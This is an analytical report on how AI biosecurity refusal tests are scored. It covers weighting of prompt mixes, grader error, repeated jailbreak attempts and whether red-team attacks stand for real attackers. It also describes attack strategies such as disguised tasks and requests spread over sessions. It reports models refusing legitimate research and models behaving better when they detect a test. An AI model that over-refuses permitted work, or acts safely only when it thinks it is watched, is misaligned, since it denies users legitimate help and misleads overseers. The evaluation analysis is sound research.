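Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards respond mainly to surface text. They first cite a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across the 16 combinations. This is weak support, because stricter systems tend to refuse more of everything even if they understand the tasks well. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is better evidence, although the test's design contributed to it. The task writers put alarming terms in many routine tasks and avoided obvious ones in the hazardous tasks, so any safeguard that relies on vocabulary would do badly. In real requests, alarming wording may match actual danger more often.

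The researchers also asked agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 per cent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 per cent when asked to do them. The researchers see this as a preliminary sign that reasoning can uncover hidden threats. But GPT-5.5 also became much more likely to reject legitimate research. In one harness, the model itself rejected 20 per cent of the routine tasks, up from 4 per cent when asked to do them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because rejecting a hazardous task counted only if they gave a correct reason. Even so, most of the change looks like greater caution, with little sign of better judgement.

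The published refusal rates may be slightly too low, because about a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result and the researchers counted those as not blocked. The researchers also don't regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe. A developer could defend refusing some of them, but would then be applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the research.

### xAI's claim about Grok 4.6

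xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026) reported that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 per cent of LatchBio's disguised hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine ones. According to xAI, it was the only system tested to exceed 50 per cent on both measures.

LatchBio confirms the claim in its own report and adds that the result held in every harness. The report doesn't repeat the exact percentages. The result applies only to the latest version of Grok 4.6, which did significantly better than the versions LatchBio had tested earlier. Nearly all of the refusals came from the model rather than a filter, the reverse of the pattern in most of the July results. Grok inspected the files and sometimes found that their contents contradicted the stated purpose.

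A system that refused tasks at random could not pass 50 per cent on both measures, because refusing 60 per cent of all tasks, for example, would leave only 40 per cent of the legitimate ones done. But 50 per cent is a low threshold. Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks and left about a third of the legitimate ones undone. With 46 hazardous tasks, the margin of error on its refusal rate is about 14 points, so it might not exceed 50 per cent on a new set of similar tasks.

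xAI also says that Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous requests more reliably than any other system tested. The July paper does not support that if "reliably" means the highest refusal rate, since its strictest combination refused 62 per cent of the hazardous tasks. The two results come from different rounds of testing, but LatchBio's own claim is narrower. It ranks Grok 4.6 first on a score that combines refusals of hazardous tasks with completions of routine ones.

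That combined score suits xAI, which considers needless refusals as serious a risk as helping someone do harm. A developer that worried more about dangerous help would give more weight to the hazardous tasks and might rank the models differently. xAI also has a commercial interest in a favourable result. LatchBio does not make Grok, but its *Latch Biosecurity* page lists the benchmark among the company's work, and publicity from a leading developer helps to establish the benchmark. The company also makes software for biologists, who lose time when agents refuse legitimate tasks. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the paper's senior researchers, has described his daily use of AI for bioengineering as frustrating. All this may have influenced how the researchers chose the routine tasks and how much weight they gave them, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

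### What outside prompts and benign controls add

Because both tests include legitimate requests, they can distinguish good judgement from general caution. One simple way to combine the two error rates is Youden's *J*, an index that *RefusalBench* also uses:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses at random scores 0, whatever its refusal rate, and a perfect one scores 1. BioTIER's results give these values:

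| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Benign requests refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 94.9% | 10.6% to 13.7% | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 2% or less | About 0.05 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the highest refusal rate, but Opus 4.8 is better at telling hazardous requests from legitimate ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on benign, borderline and dual-use biology prompts, makes the same general point that refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. On LatchBio's tasks, nearly every combination in the July paper would have a negative *J* because it refused more legitimate work than hazardous work. Grok 4.6 would score about 0.24 if every routine task it didn't complete were counted as a refusal.

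Neither test has perfectly matched controls. BioTIER's benign prompts are shorter and less practical than its dangerous ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style, which would make its judgement look better than it is. LatchBio's routine tasks contain more alarming language than its hazardous ones, which would make a model's judgement look worse than it is. Better controls would match the dangerous requests in length, vocabulary and level of detail, and differ only in whether the answer would be dangerous.

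Outside prompts also test for weaknesses that a developer did not think to look for, such as the BioTIER theme that most models failed. That advantage can fade once developers have the prompts. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers for testing before release, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one developer running all 542 prompts on its own model. SecureBio has withheld some prompts to check whether a model has been trained on the rest. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, although SecureBio says its funders had no role in the prompts, method or analysis.

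## How the mix of prompts changes a safety figure

SecureBio's BioTIER score pools 249 prompts from its highest-risk tier with 149 dual-use prompts, so the highest-risk tier carries 63 per cent of the weight. If SecureBio had written equal numbers of each, any model that handles the two tiers differently would have received a different score for the same behaviour. Scores on tests that combine production prompts with attack prompts also depend on the mix, and the effect of changing the mix can be larger than the difference between two models.

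### Pooled scores as weighted averages

Suppose a test draws on several sources of prompts. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the share of safe answers on source *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is that source's share of the test, the pooled score is:

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub>

Take a model that scores 0.97 on production-like prompts and 0.88 on attack prompts. With 80 per cent production-like prompts and 20 per cent attacks, and then with the shares reversed, its pooled scores are:

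0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.952

0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.898

The unsafe share more than doubles, from 4.8 to 10.2 per cent, although the model is the same.

The mix can also decide which of two models looks safer. In OpenAI's 2025 biology tests, ChatGPT agent did better than GPT-5 Thinking on production prompts but worse on red-team prompts. ChatGPT agent would therefore score better on a pooled test if fewer than about 22 per cent of the prompts came from red-teaming, and GPT-5 Thinking would score better if more did. The differences between these two models may be due to chance, but there is a crossover point like this for any two models that each do better on one of the two sources.

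A reader who has only the pooled score can still work out the highest possible failure rate on attack prompts. If attack prompts make up a share *w* of the test and a share *U* of all answers are unsafe, the unsafe share on attack prompts cannot exceed *U* / *w*. GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe answers to 3.0 per cent of OpenAI's pooled dual-use prompts. It could therefore have failed on up to 30 per cent of the attack prompts if they made up a tenth of the test, but on no more than 6 per cent if they made up half.

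The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of very strong attacks in the pooled set. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 89.7 per cent of the severe attacks in OpenAI's fixed attack set but on only 5.7 per cent of the severe prompts in the pooled set. Even if all its pooled failures came from attacks as strong as those in the fixed set, such attacks could make up at most about 6 per cent of the severe prompts (5.7 / 89.7). Sol's pooled score of 0.943 therefore mostly reflects its performance on easier prompts.

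### A false improvement

Now suppose that a developer tests one model on an equal mix of the two sources and tests its successor on an 80/20 mix.

| Model | Production-like | Attack | Mix | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.97 | 0.88 | 50/50 | 0.925 |
| Later | 0.96 | 0.87 | 80/20 | 0.942 |

The later model is worse on both kinds of prompt, but its pooled score is 1.7 points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The change in the pooled score has two parts:

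*S*<sub>later</sub> − *S*<sub>earlier</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>later</sub>(*s*<sub>later</sub> − *s*<sub>earlier</sub>) + Σ (*w*<sub>later</sub> − *w*<sub>earlier</sub>) *s*<sub>earlier</sub>

The first sum, −0.010, is the change in the model, weighted by the new mix. The second, +0.027, is the effect of changing the test. Running the earlier model on the new mix removes the second effect. The earlier model would score 0.952, so the later model's 0.942 would correctly appear as a decline.

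A developer can make this error unintentionally. Production prompts are easy to collect, so over time they may outnumber attacks that took specialists weeks to write, which raises the score. Routine maintenance can lower it. If testers replace old attacks that every model resists with new ones that work, a better model may receive a lower score. Readers can make the same error when they compare scores from different system cards.

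If the developer publishes the score for each source, readers can calculate the pooled score for any mix and choose the one that fits what they want to know.

### Three questions that need different figures

| Question | Figure that answers it | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often do unsafe answers occur in traffic? | Unsafe answers as a share of all answers | A representative production sample |
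| How does the model behave when it gets a dangerous request? | Unsafe answers as a share of answers to dangerous requests | Many dangerous prompts, plain and disguised |
| Does a determined attacker succeed? | The chance of at least one unsafe answer within a stated number of tries | Live attacks that adapt to the model's answers |

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous biology request, so a billion conversations contain 10,000 of them. A model that fails on 3.1 per cent of these requests gives 310 unsafe answers, and one that fails on 12.1 per cent gives 1,210. A model with no biology safeguards would give 10,000, yet its answers would still be safe in 99.999 per cent of conversations. A very low rate of unsafe answers in production traffic may therefore show only that few people make dangerous requests. A failure rate of 12.1 per cent on red-team prompts also doesn't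 mean that one in eight users receives dangerous help.

Government guidance makes a similar distinction. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state whether a test represents a typical or a malicious user, and whether that user gets one try or hundreds.

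For GPT-5.5's general safety, OpenAI reports scores on difficult production cases, estimated rates in traffic, and a worst-case success rate against an adaptive attacker. It rightly keeps these three types of figure separate, but it publishes no traffic estimate for biology.

### What happens over repeated attempts

If each try has the same chance *u* of drawing an unsafe answer, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* tries is:

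1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies this to ChatGPT agent's unsafe shares on OpenAI's two biology sets.

| Tries | Production prompts | Red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 72.5% |
| 50 | 79.3% | 99.8% |

An attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after six tries at the higher rate and after 23 at the lower one. The ratio between the two columns falls from 3.9 to 1.3 as the number of tries grows, so reporting only the 50-try result would make the gap look small.

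The formula is correct if every try uses a new prompt drawn at random from the set. A real user who meets a refusal usually tries again on the same subject, often with nearly the same words, and the results of those tries are linked. How closely they are linked depends on why the model fails. A single-try failure rate of 12.1 per cent could come from any of these patterns:

| Pattern of failure | Average chance of an unsafe answer when someone sends one prompt five times |
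|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 12.1% of the time | 47.5% |
| 24.2% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 23.4% |
| 12.1% of prompts fail every time, the rest never | 12.1% |

Evaluators need to run each prompt several times to distinguish these patterns. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises a NIST statistical guide that splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one of the guide's examples, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two reasoning tasks but answered individual questions more consistently on one than on the other. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports a study of 14 models with five runs per task, in which the same system often produced different outcomes on the same task. The distinction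 matters because a developer can fix a known set of failing prompts more easily than failures that occur on different prompts from run to run.

Attackers also learn, which makes the formula's estimate too low. Someone who reads each refusal can drop what didn't work, so the tenth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Repetition has the opposite effect on the estimate, so there is no reliable way to convert a single-try score into an attacker's chance of success. Testers have to let attackers try repeatedly and report the number of tries.

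### How grading errors shrink the gap

All these figures also depend on the model that grades the answers. Suppose that the grader catches a share *q* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones. If the true unsafe share is *u*, the measured share *m* is:

*m* = *q* *u* + *f*(1 − *u*)

With *q* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.02, a true unsafe share of 3 per cent is measured as about 4.6 per cent, and a true share of 12 per cent as about 12.6 per cent.

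| | Production | Attack | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe share | 3.00% | 12.00% | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Measured unsafe share | 4.64% | 12.56% | 7.9 | 2.7 |

The false alarms add nearly two points to each column, which is a much larger proportional change for the small number than for the large one. If the grader is equally accurate on both sets, the measured difference between them is always the true difference multiplied by *q* − *f*, which is 0.88 here.

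If the error rates are known, an evaluator can reverse the calculation, as epidemiologists do for imperfect diagnostic tests:

*u* = (*m* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*)

With these invented error rates, ChatGPT agent's measured shares of 3.1 and 12.1 per cent would correspond to true shares of 1.25 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of about nine instead of four. But small changes in the assumed error rates can change the result a lot. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 per cent of safe answers instead of 2, the production figure would fall from 1.25 to about 0.1 per cent. OpenAI doesn't publish error rates for its biology grader, so the correction can only show how uncertain the ratio is. Some graders must wrongly flag fewer safe answers than this example assumes, because Astra's score of 0.998 on severe prompts would be almost impossible if the rate there were 2 per cent.

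False alarms are an even greater problem in production traffic, where nearly every answer is safe. Suppose 56 answers in 100,000 are unsafe, and the grader catches about 50 of them but wrongly flags just one safe answer in 2,000. That adds about 50 false alarms, so about half of its flags will be wrong.

Graders' accuracy also varies with the material. In a test, OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour by its coding agents caught 97.6 per cent of clearly serious cases but only 69 per cent of borderline ones. If unsafe answers to attack prompts tend to be borderline, because the attacker has disguised the request or settled for partial help, a grader will miss more of them. If it caught 69 per cent of unsafe answers to attack prompts and 97.6 per cent of those to production prompts, with the same 2 per cent of false alarms, the true gap of 9.0 points would be measured as 5.2. A grader that raised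 more false alarms on attack prompts could instead exaggerate the gap.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to permitted translation requests, where the grader marked acceptable answers as unsafe. A grading error like this can look like a change in the model. OpenAI left the figure in its table with a note and gave no corrected score. If the true score equalled the predecessor's, more than half of the answers marked unsafe would have been acceptable. The size of the error also depends on the prompt mix, because a test with twice as many translation requests would contain roughly twice as many wrongly marked answers.

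OpenAI suspects a similar problem in its estimates of how often GPT-5.5 invents facts. It believes removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms, and may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking differently. Even a comparison of two models on the same prompts can therefore be wrong if the grader misjudges one model's answers more often than the other's. A biology grader might, for example, mistake a detailed but permitted explanation for dangerous help more often than it misreads a refusal.

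### What a perfect score can rule out

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent prompts without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

| Prompts passed without a failure | Failure rates above this are unlikely |
|---|---|
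| 140 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

At the rate in the right-hand column, a second batch of the same size would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. A model with no failures on 1,000 prompts could therefore still be likely to fail at least once in the next 1,000. If the grader catches only 90 per cent of unsafe answers, the limit rises from 3 / *n* to about 3.3 / *n*.

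GPT-5.4 Thinking scored perfectly on extremism in the Production Benchmarks but had 4.6 violations per 100,000 answers in real traffic. A test would need about 65,000 representative prompts for a perfect score to show that a rate that high is unlikely.

The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, because the calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution. Ten thousand ordinary biology questions without a failure are therefore almost no evidence of how the model handles attacks.

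### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt is to fail, because a prompt that fails once in a thousand runs looks the same as one that never fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues, who are mainly at Anthropic, use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

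They begin by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Among more queries, the worst one will tend to have a higher probability. If *p*<sub>n</sub> is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the researchers expect the tail of the distribution to follow a power law:

−ln *p*<sub>n</sub> = *C* *n*<sup>−α</sup>

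The researchers fit *C* and α to the ten test queries most likely to draw an unsafe answer, then extend the curve. In an example with invented values, the worst query in 100 draws an unsafe answer once in 10,000 runs, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. If *p* is the probability of an unsafe answer, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will draw an unsafe answer about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

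Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used small samples of these queries to forecast results on larger samples, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast results on 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

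Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more, though mostly on very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have fixed.

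Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets a single answer:

1 − Π(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)

This is the repeated-attempt formula with a separate probability for each query. Their forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, based on 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They found that the total risk can be high even when each query has only a small chance of working, because the small chances add up.

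Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller, more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold. That is encouraging, but the check required more than a million answers, and an answer can contain a key term without helping anyone.

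The method does not solve the problem of the prompt mix. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, the simulated attackers didn't adapt, and no forecast reached further than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast for a real service would have to extend the curve much further than they tested. A developer could use the method to estimate how failures would grow among many users with similar prompts, but not to predict from production prompts what red-teamers will find.

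### Reporting rules and current guidance

A safety report can prevent most of these errors by giving a separate score for each prompt source, and the weights if it also gives a pooled score. It should also give the number of prompts from each source, which affects the margin of error. Suppose the 80/20 test in the first example contained 1,000 production-like prompts and 250 attacks. The 95 per cent margin of error would be 1.2 percentage points on the pooled score of 0.952 but 4.0 points on the attack score of 0.88. Readers given only the pooled score and its margin would think the test had measured resistance to attack much more precisely than it had.

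Comparing models over time requires a fixed set of prompts, run on every model with the same grader. But developers learn from a fixed set, and models eventually pass nearly all of it. A report therefore also needs fresh attacks that played no part in training, to show whether the improvement extends beyond familiar prompts. When testers replace the fixed set, they should run at least one older model on both versions so that readers can see how much of the change in the score comes from the new prompts. The report should also give the grader's error rates for each source of prompts and the number of tries each attacker had.

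Two of the most detailed guidance documents cover parts of this list.

| Rule | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores by source | Asks evaluators to measure sub-components separately, but doesn't mention prompt sources | Asks which kind of user the test represents |
| Weights and set sizes | Asks for the aggregation method, a justified number of prompts and a measure of uncertainty | Asks for a detailed description of the dataset and for confidence intervals |
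| Fixed comparison | Asks for the same criteria and graders, and for version labels | Asks for the versions of the tested model and the grader |
| Fresh, held-out prompts | Asks evaluators to keep tuning data and final test data separate | Proposes keeping part of the test data private |
| Grader error | Asks evaluators to check automated grading against human judgements | Asks how far people audited the grading, and warns that automated graders can miscount refusals |

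Neither document explicitly recommends reporting scores by prompt source or the weights in a pooled safety score. The international guidance also excludes red-team tests and automated refusal tests from its scope. Its advice fits biology refusal tests well, but a developer could ignore all of it in those tests and still follow the guidance.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft set of voluntary practices in January 2026. According to the Princeton comment, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. If each item were also labeled by source, readers could recalculate the score for any mix of prompts. The draft focuses on capabilities, though many of its practices apply to other properties such as robustness.

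The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. An appendix requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show external validity, meaning the results hold under real conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that testers' methods must match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. A developer could hardly show this with a score pooled from an unknown mix of prompts, because attackers and ordinary users send different ones. Signatories must also submit a report on risks, safeguards and external evaluations before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

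Government programmes are also beginning to use held-out testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes tests on data the models have not seen. The first tests are for models that process images and text, and do not measure refusals.

Developers have good reason to keep dangerous prompts and working attacks secret. ISED recommends that public reports describe the dataset at a high level and leave out anything that could help an attacker, with fuller details shared with trusted bodies. A developer could report that a test contained 1,000 production prompts and 250 red-team prompts, with a score for each group, without revealing any biology or method of attack.

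## Whether constructed attacks stand for real attackers

When a developer publishes separate scores for production prompts and attack prompts, readers still have to decide how much weight each deserves. The case for giving more weight to the attack score has four steps:

1. Severe biological harm would come from a few determined users, not from the ordinary users behind nearly all traffic.
2. Those few users choose what to send.
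3. Attack prompts resemble what they would send more closely than production prompts do.
4. The attack score is therefore closer to the risk that matters.

The argument can be written as a sum over groups of users. Suppose that group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> members, that the model gives each of them forbidden help with probability *u*<sub>g</sub>, and that such help leads on average to an amount of harm *v*<sub>g</sub>. The expected harm is:

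*H* = Σ *n*<sub>g</sub> *u*<sub>g</sub> *v*<sub>g</sub>

For most users *v* is close to zero because they don't want to hurt anyone, so even a high failure rate on their prompts adds little risk. If ten attackers are the only users with a substantial *v*, nearly all the risk depends on their *u*. No test measures *u* for these attackers directly, so the question is which set of prompts estimates it better.

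### Who could cause severe harm

OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent supports the first step. It covers two routes to severe harm. In one, a novice uses the model to acquire or make a known biological threat, and in the other, an expert uses it to create, modify or deploy one. The company considered lone individuals, terrorist organisations and states, and concluded that any of them would have to probe the model persistently.

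OpenAI built this threat model from scenarios and expert judgement, and acknowledges that the analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort.

The first step also leaves out accidents. OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual use covers beneficial research that could enable a biological threat "intentionally or accidentally". Well-meaning researchers who receive dangerous help will have asked for it in ordinary words, so production prompts represent them better than any attack does.

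### What attackers can choose

Attackers choose their own prompts, but this doesn't always make the attack score the better measure. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so an average over a fixed set can understate what a persistent person will get. Attackers can also choose their model. Refusal rates on SecureBio's BioTIER test ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent across models, so someone refused by one model may try another. A developer can use its attack score to judge how much its own model adds to the risk, but not whether an attacker will fail.

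Lack of knowledge limits a novice's choices. OpenAI had seven specialists each spend three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent trained only to be helpful. The specialists judged that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement, and that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. Such a person might start with clumsy requests and learn from each refusal.

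A patient attacker may also avoid sending anything that looks like an attack. OpenAI considers the possibility that someone gathers harmless-looking answers over several sessions and combines them, or spreads requests over several accounts. Each prompt would then resemble an ordinary dual-use question, which is closer to the production set than to the attack set. But grading each answer separately would miss the danger with either set.

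### How closely test attacks resemble real ones

The third step is the least certain. The 16 specialists who produced the red-team prompts for ChatGPT agent had relevant PhDs and had attacked OpenAI's models before. Unlike a real attacker, they also had OpenAI's scoring rubrics, which were based on its threat model, so they knew which content counted as dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute had an even greater advantage in its tests, because it could read the monitors' reasoning and the text of the policy.

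The 12.1 per cent failure rate on the specialists' prompts is therefore probably too high for a novice's first attempts. It may be about right for a novice who copies a working jailbreak, and OpenAI monitors social media for shared jailbreaks. The specialists are a better match for the expert route in the threat model, although, unlike real attackers, they did not risk being reported to the police.

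Synthetic attacks raise other doubts. Their wording may be unnatural, which could bias the score in either direction: a model may find a strange prompt easy to identify as an attack, or it may never have learned to refuse prompts of that kind. They may also be repetitive. If a set of *n* prompts comes in groups of *m* that share a template, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent prompts is:

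*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

A test of 400 prompts built from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template, is only as informative as a test of about 60 independent prompts. Its margin of error is 2.6 times as wide as it would be if all 400 prompts were independent.

Constructed prompts can still give results that agree with those from real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked models by how often they misbehaved when continuing WildChat conversations. They compared this ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mainly reflect general model quality. The comparison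 also covers misbehaviour of every kind, so it doesn't show that constructed attack prompts about biology would rank models correctly.

Another objection is that an answer can break the policy without being useful to an attacker. The seven specialists reported that ChatGPT agent still gave incorrect details, which could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. A grader that checks only whether an answer contains forbidden help would mark some of these answers unsafe. In the formula for expected harm, the attack score estimates *u* but not *v*. This objection will weaken as models become more accurate.

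Most of these objections are reasons to think the attack score is a poor estimate of how often attackers will succeed. They don't make the production score a better guide to deliberate misuse, because wrong answers to production prompts are no more useful, and most people who send those prompts aren't trying to get past the safeguards. For deliberate misuse, the attack score deserves more weight than the production score as evidence that a weakness exists.

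### Evidence from real attempts

The best check on the third step would be to compare test attacks with the prompts of people who tried to misuse a model. OpenAI says it scans conversations with ChatGPT agent, has biothreat experts review suspicious ones, bans users who try to create a biological threat and may notify the police in extreme cases. The system card gives no count of such attempts, even for earlier models. OpenAI published it on launch day, so it could not have included figures for the agent itself.

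Sheahan and Carroll list biological risk among the 19 categories they track in OpenAI's traffic, but they report results for the categories together and give no separate rate for biology in the text. A biology rate would count unsafe answers rather than attempts, so it would not include attackers whom the model refused every time.

A count of banned accounts would also be hard to interpret, because it could include students and researchers whom reviewers had misjudged and would leave out attackers whom nobody noticed. A breakdown of confirmed attempts by type would be more useful. The types could include plain requests, known jailbreaks, disguised research projects and requests spread over many sessions. If most were plain requests, a test such as BioTIER would be a better guide to real attackers than a set of elaborate jailbreaks. Developers could publish that breakdown without revealing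 any prompts.

### Attack sets that age

Constructed attacks can also be weaker than real ones. Once testers have used an attack, the developer can train the model to resist it, which raises scores on the old set even if new attacks still work. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on OpenAI's pooled biology set but failed on about nine in ten severe attacks in the later fixed set.

Keeping the test prompts secret is a partial remedy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a separate benchmark for general safety, with more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. Developers can't train on the private prompts. But secrecy protects a jailbreak test less well, because developers can train a model to resist known jailbreak techniques without seeing the test. An earlier version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark made its attacks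 by applying such techniques to ordinary safety prompts.

Developers therefore need to keep looking for new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company repeated old jailbreaks and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI's own attackers may still share blind spots with the people who trained the model.

A small team can easily miss something that a larger number of attackers will find. Suppose that each tester has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering a particular weakness. The chance that all 16 testers miss it is:

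(1 − 0.05)<sup>16</sup> = 0.44

If 100 attackers with the same skill then try the released model, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one will find it. OpenAI accepts that people may discover unknown jailbreaks after release.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may behave more cautiously in a test than it would with a real attacker because it detects the test. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for deception and other unwanted behaviour by the model itself. If models also refuse more dangerous biology requests when they detect a test, attack scores overstate their safety.

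Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether a conversation was a test, and also checked how often the possibility came up unprompted in its reasoning.

| Conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Resampled traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
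| SWE-Bench coding test | 100% | 0% |

Williams and colleagues found that the model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The figures in the second column are much lower than those in the first, so a model that can identify a test when asked often doesn't mention it while working, though it could still have noticed.

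The low rates for real and resampled traffic come from conversations that Williams and colleagues drew at random. A filtered production set might be easier to recognise, because a filter for alarming requests may also select conversations in which users were testing the model's limits.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's answer. Zhuang and Aranguri (*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, 2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested.

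| What the model's reasoning suggested | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of neither in particular | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model refused 44.7 per cent of the time overall. If suspicion of a test caused all the extra refusals, a model that never became suspicious would have refused about 35 per cent of the time, and the test would overstate the model's safety by about ten points. Ten points is probably near the upper end of the overstatement, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose the prompts that made the model most suspicious. More blatantly harmful prompts may also cause both the suspicion and the refusals. They tried to establish cause by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but they give contradictory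 accounts of whether the safety sentences raised or lowered refusals.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested. They then fixed each neuron's activity at its average over the rest of the model's reasoning. This reduced the share of runs in which models mentioned being tested from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and the test, to at most 1.4 per cent.

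QwQ-32B, another open model, also refused fewer harmful requests after the change, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test. The missing text about testing explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals. About half came from signals in the same neurons that directly promote refusal. Suppressing test awareness may therefore also disable part of the refusal mechanism, so a fall in refusals doesn't prove that the model had been refusing because it recognised a test.

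*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test, but the features may also have influenced its behaviour in other ways.

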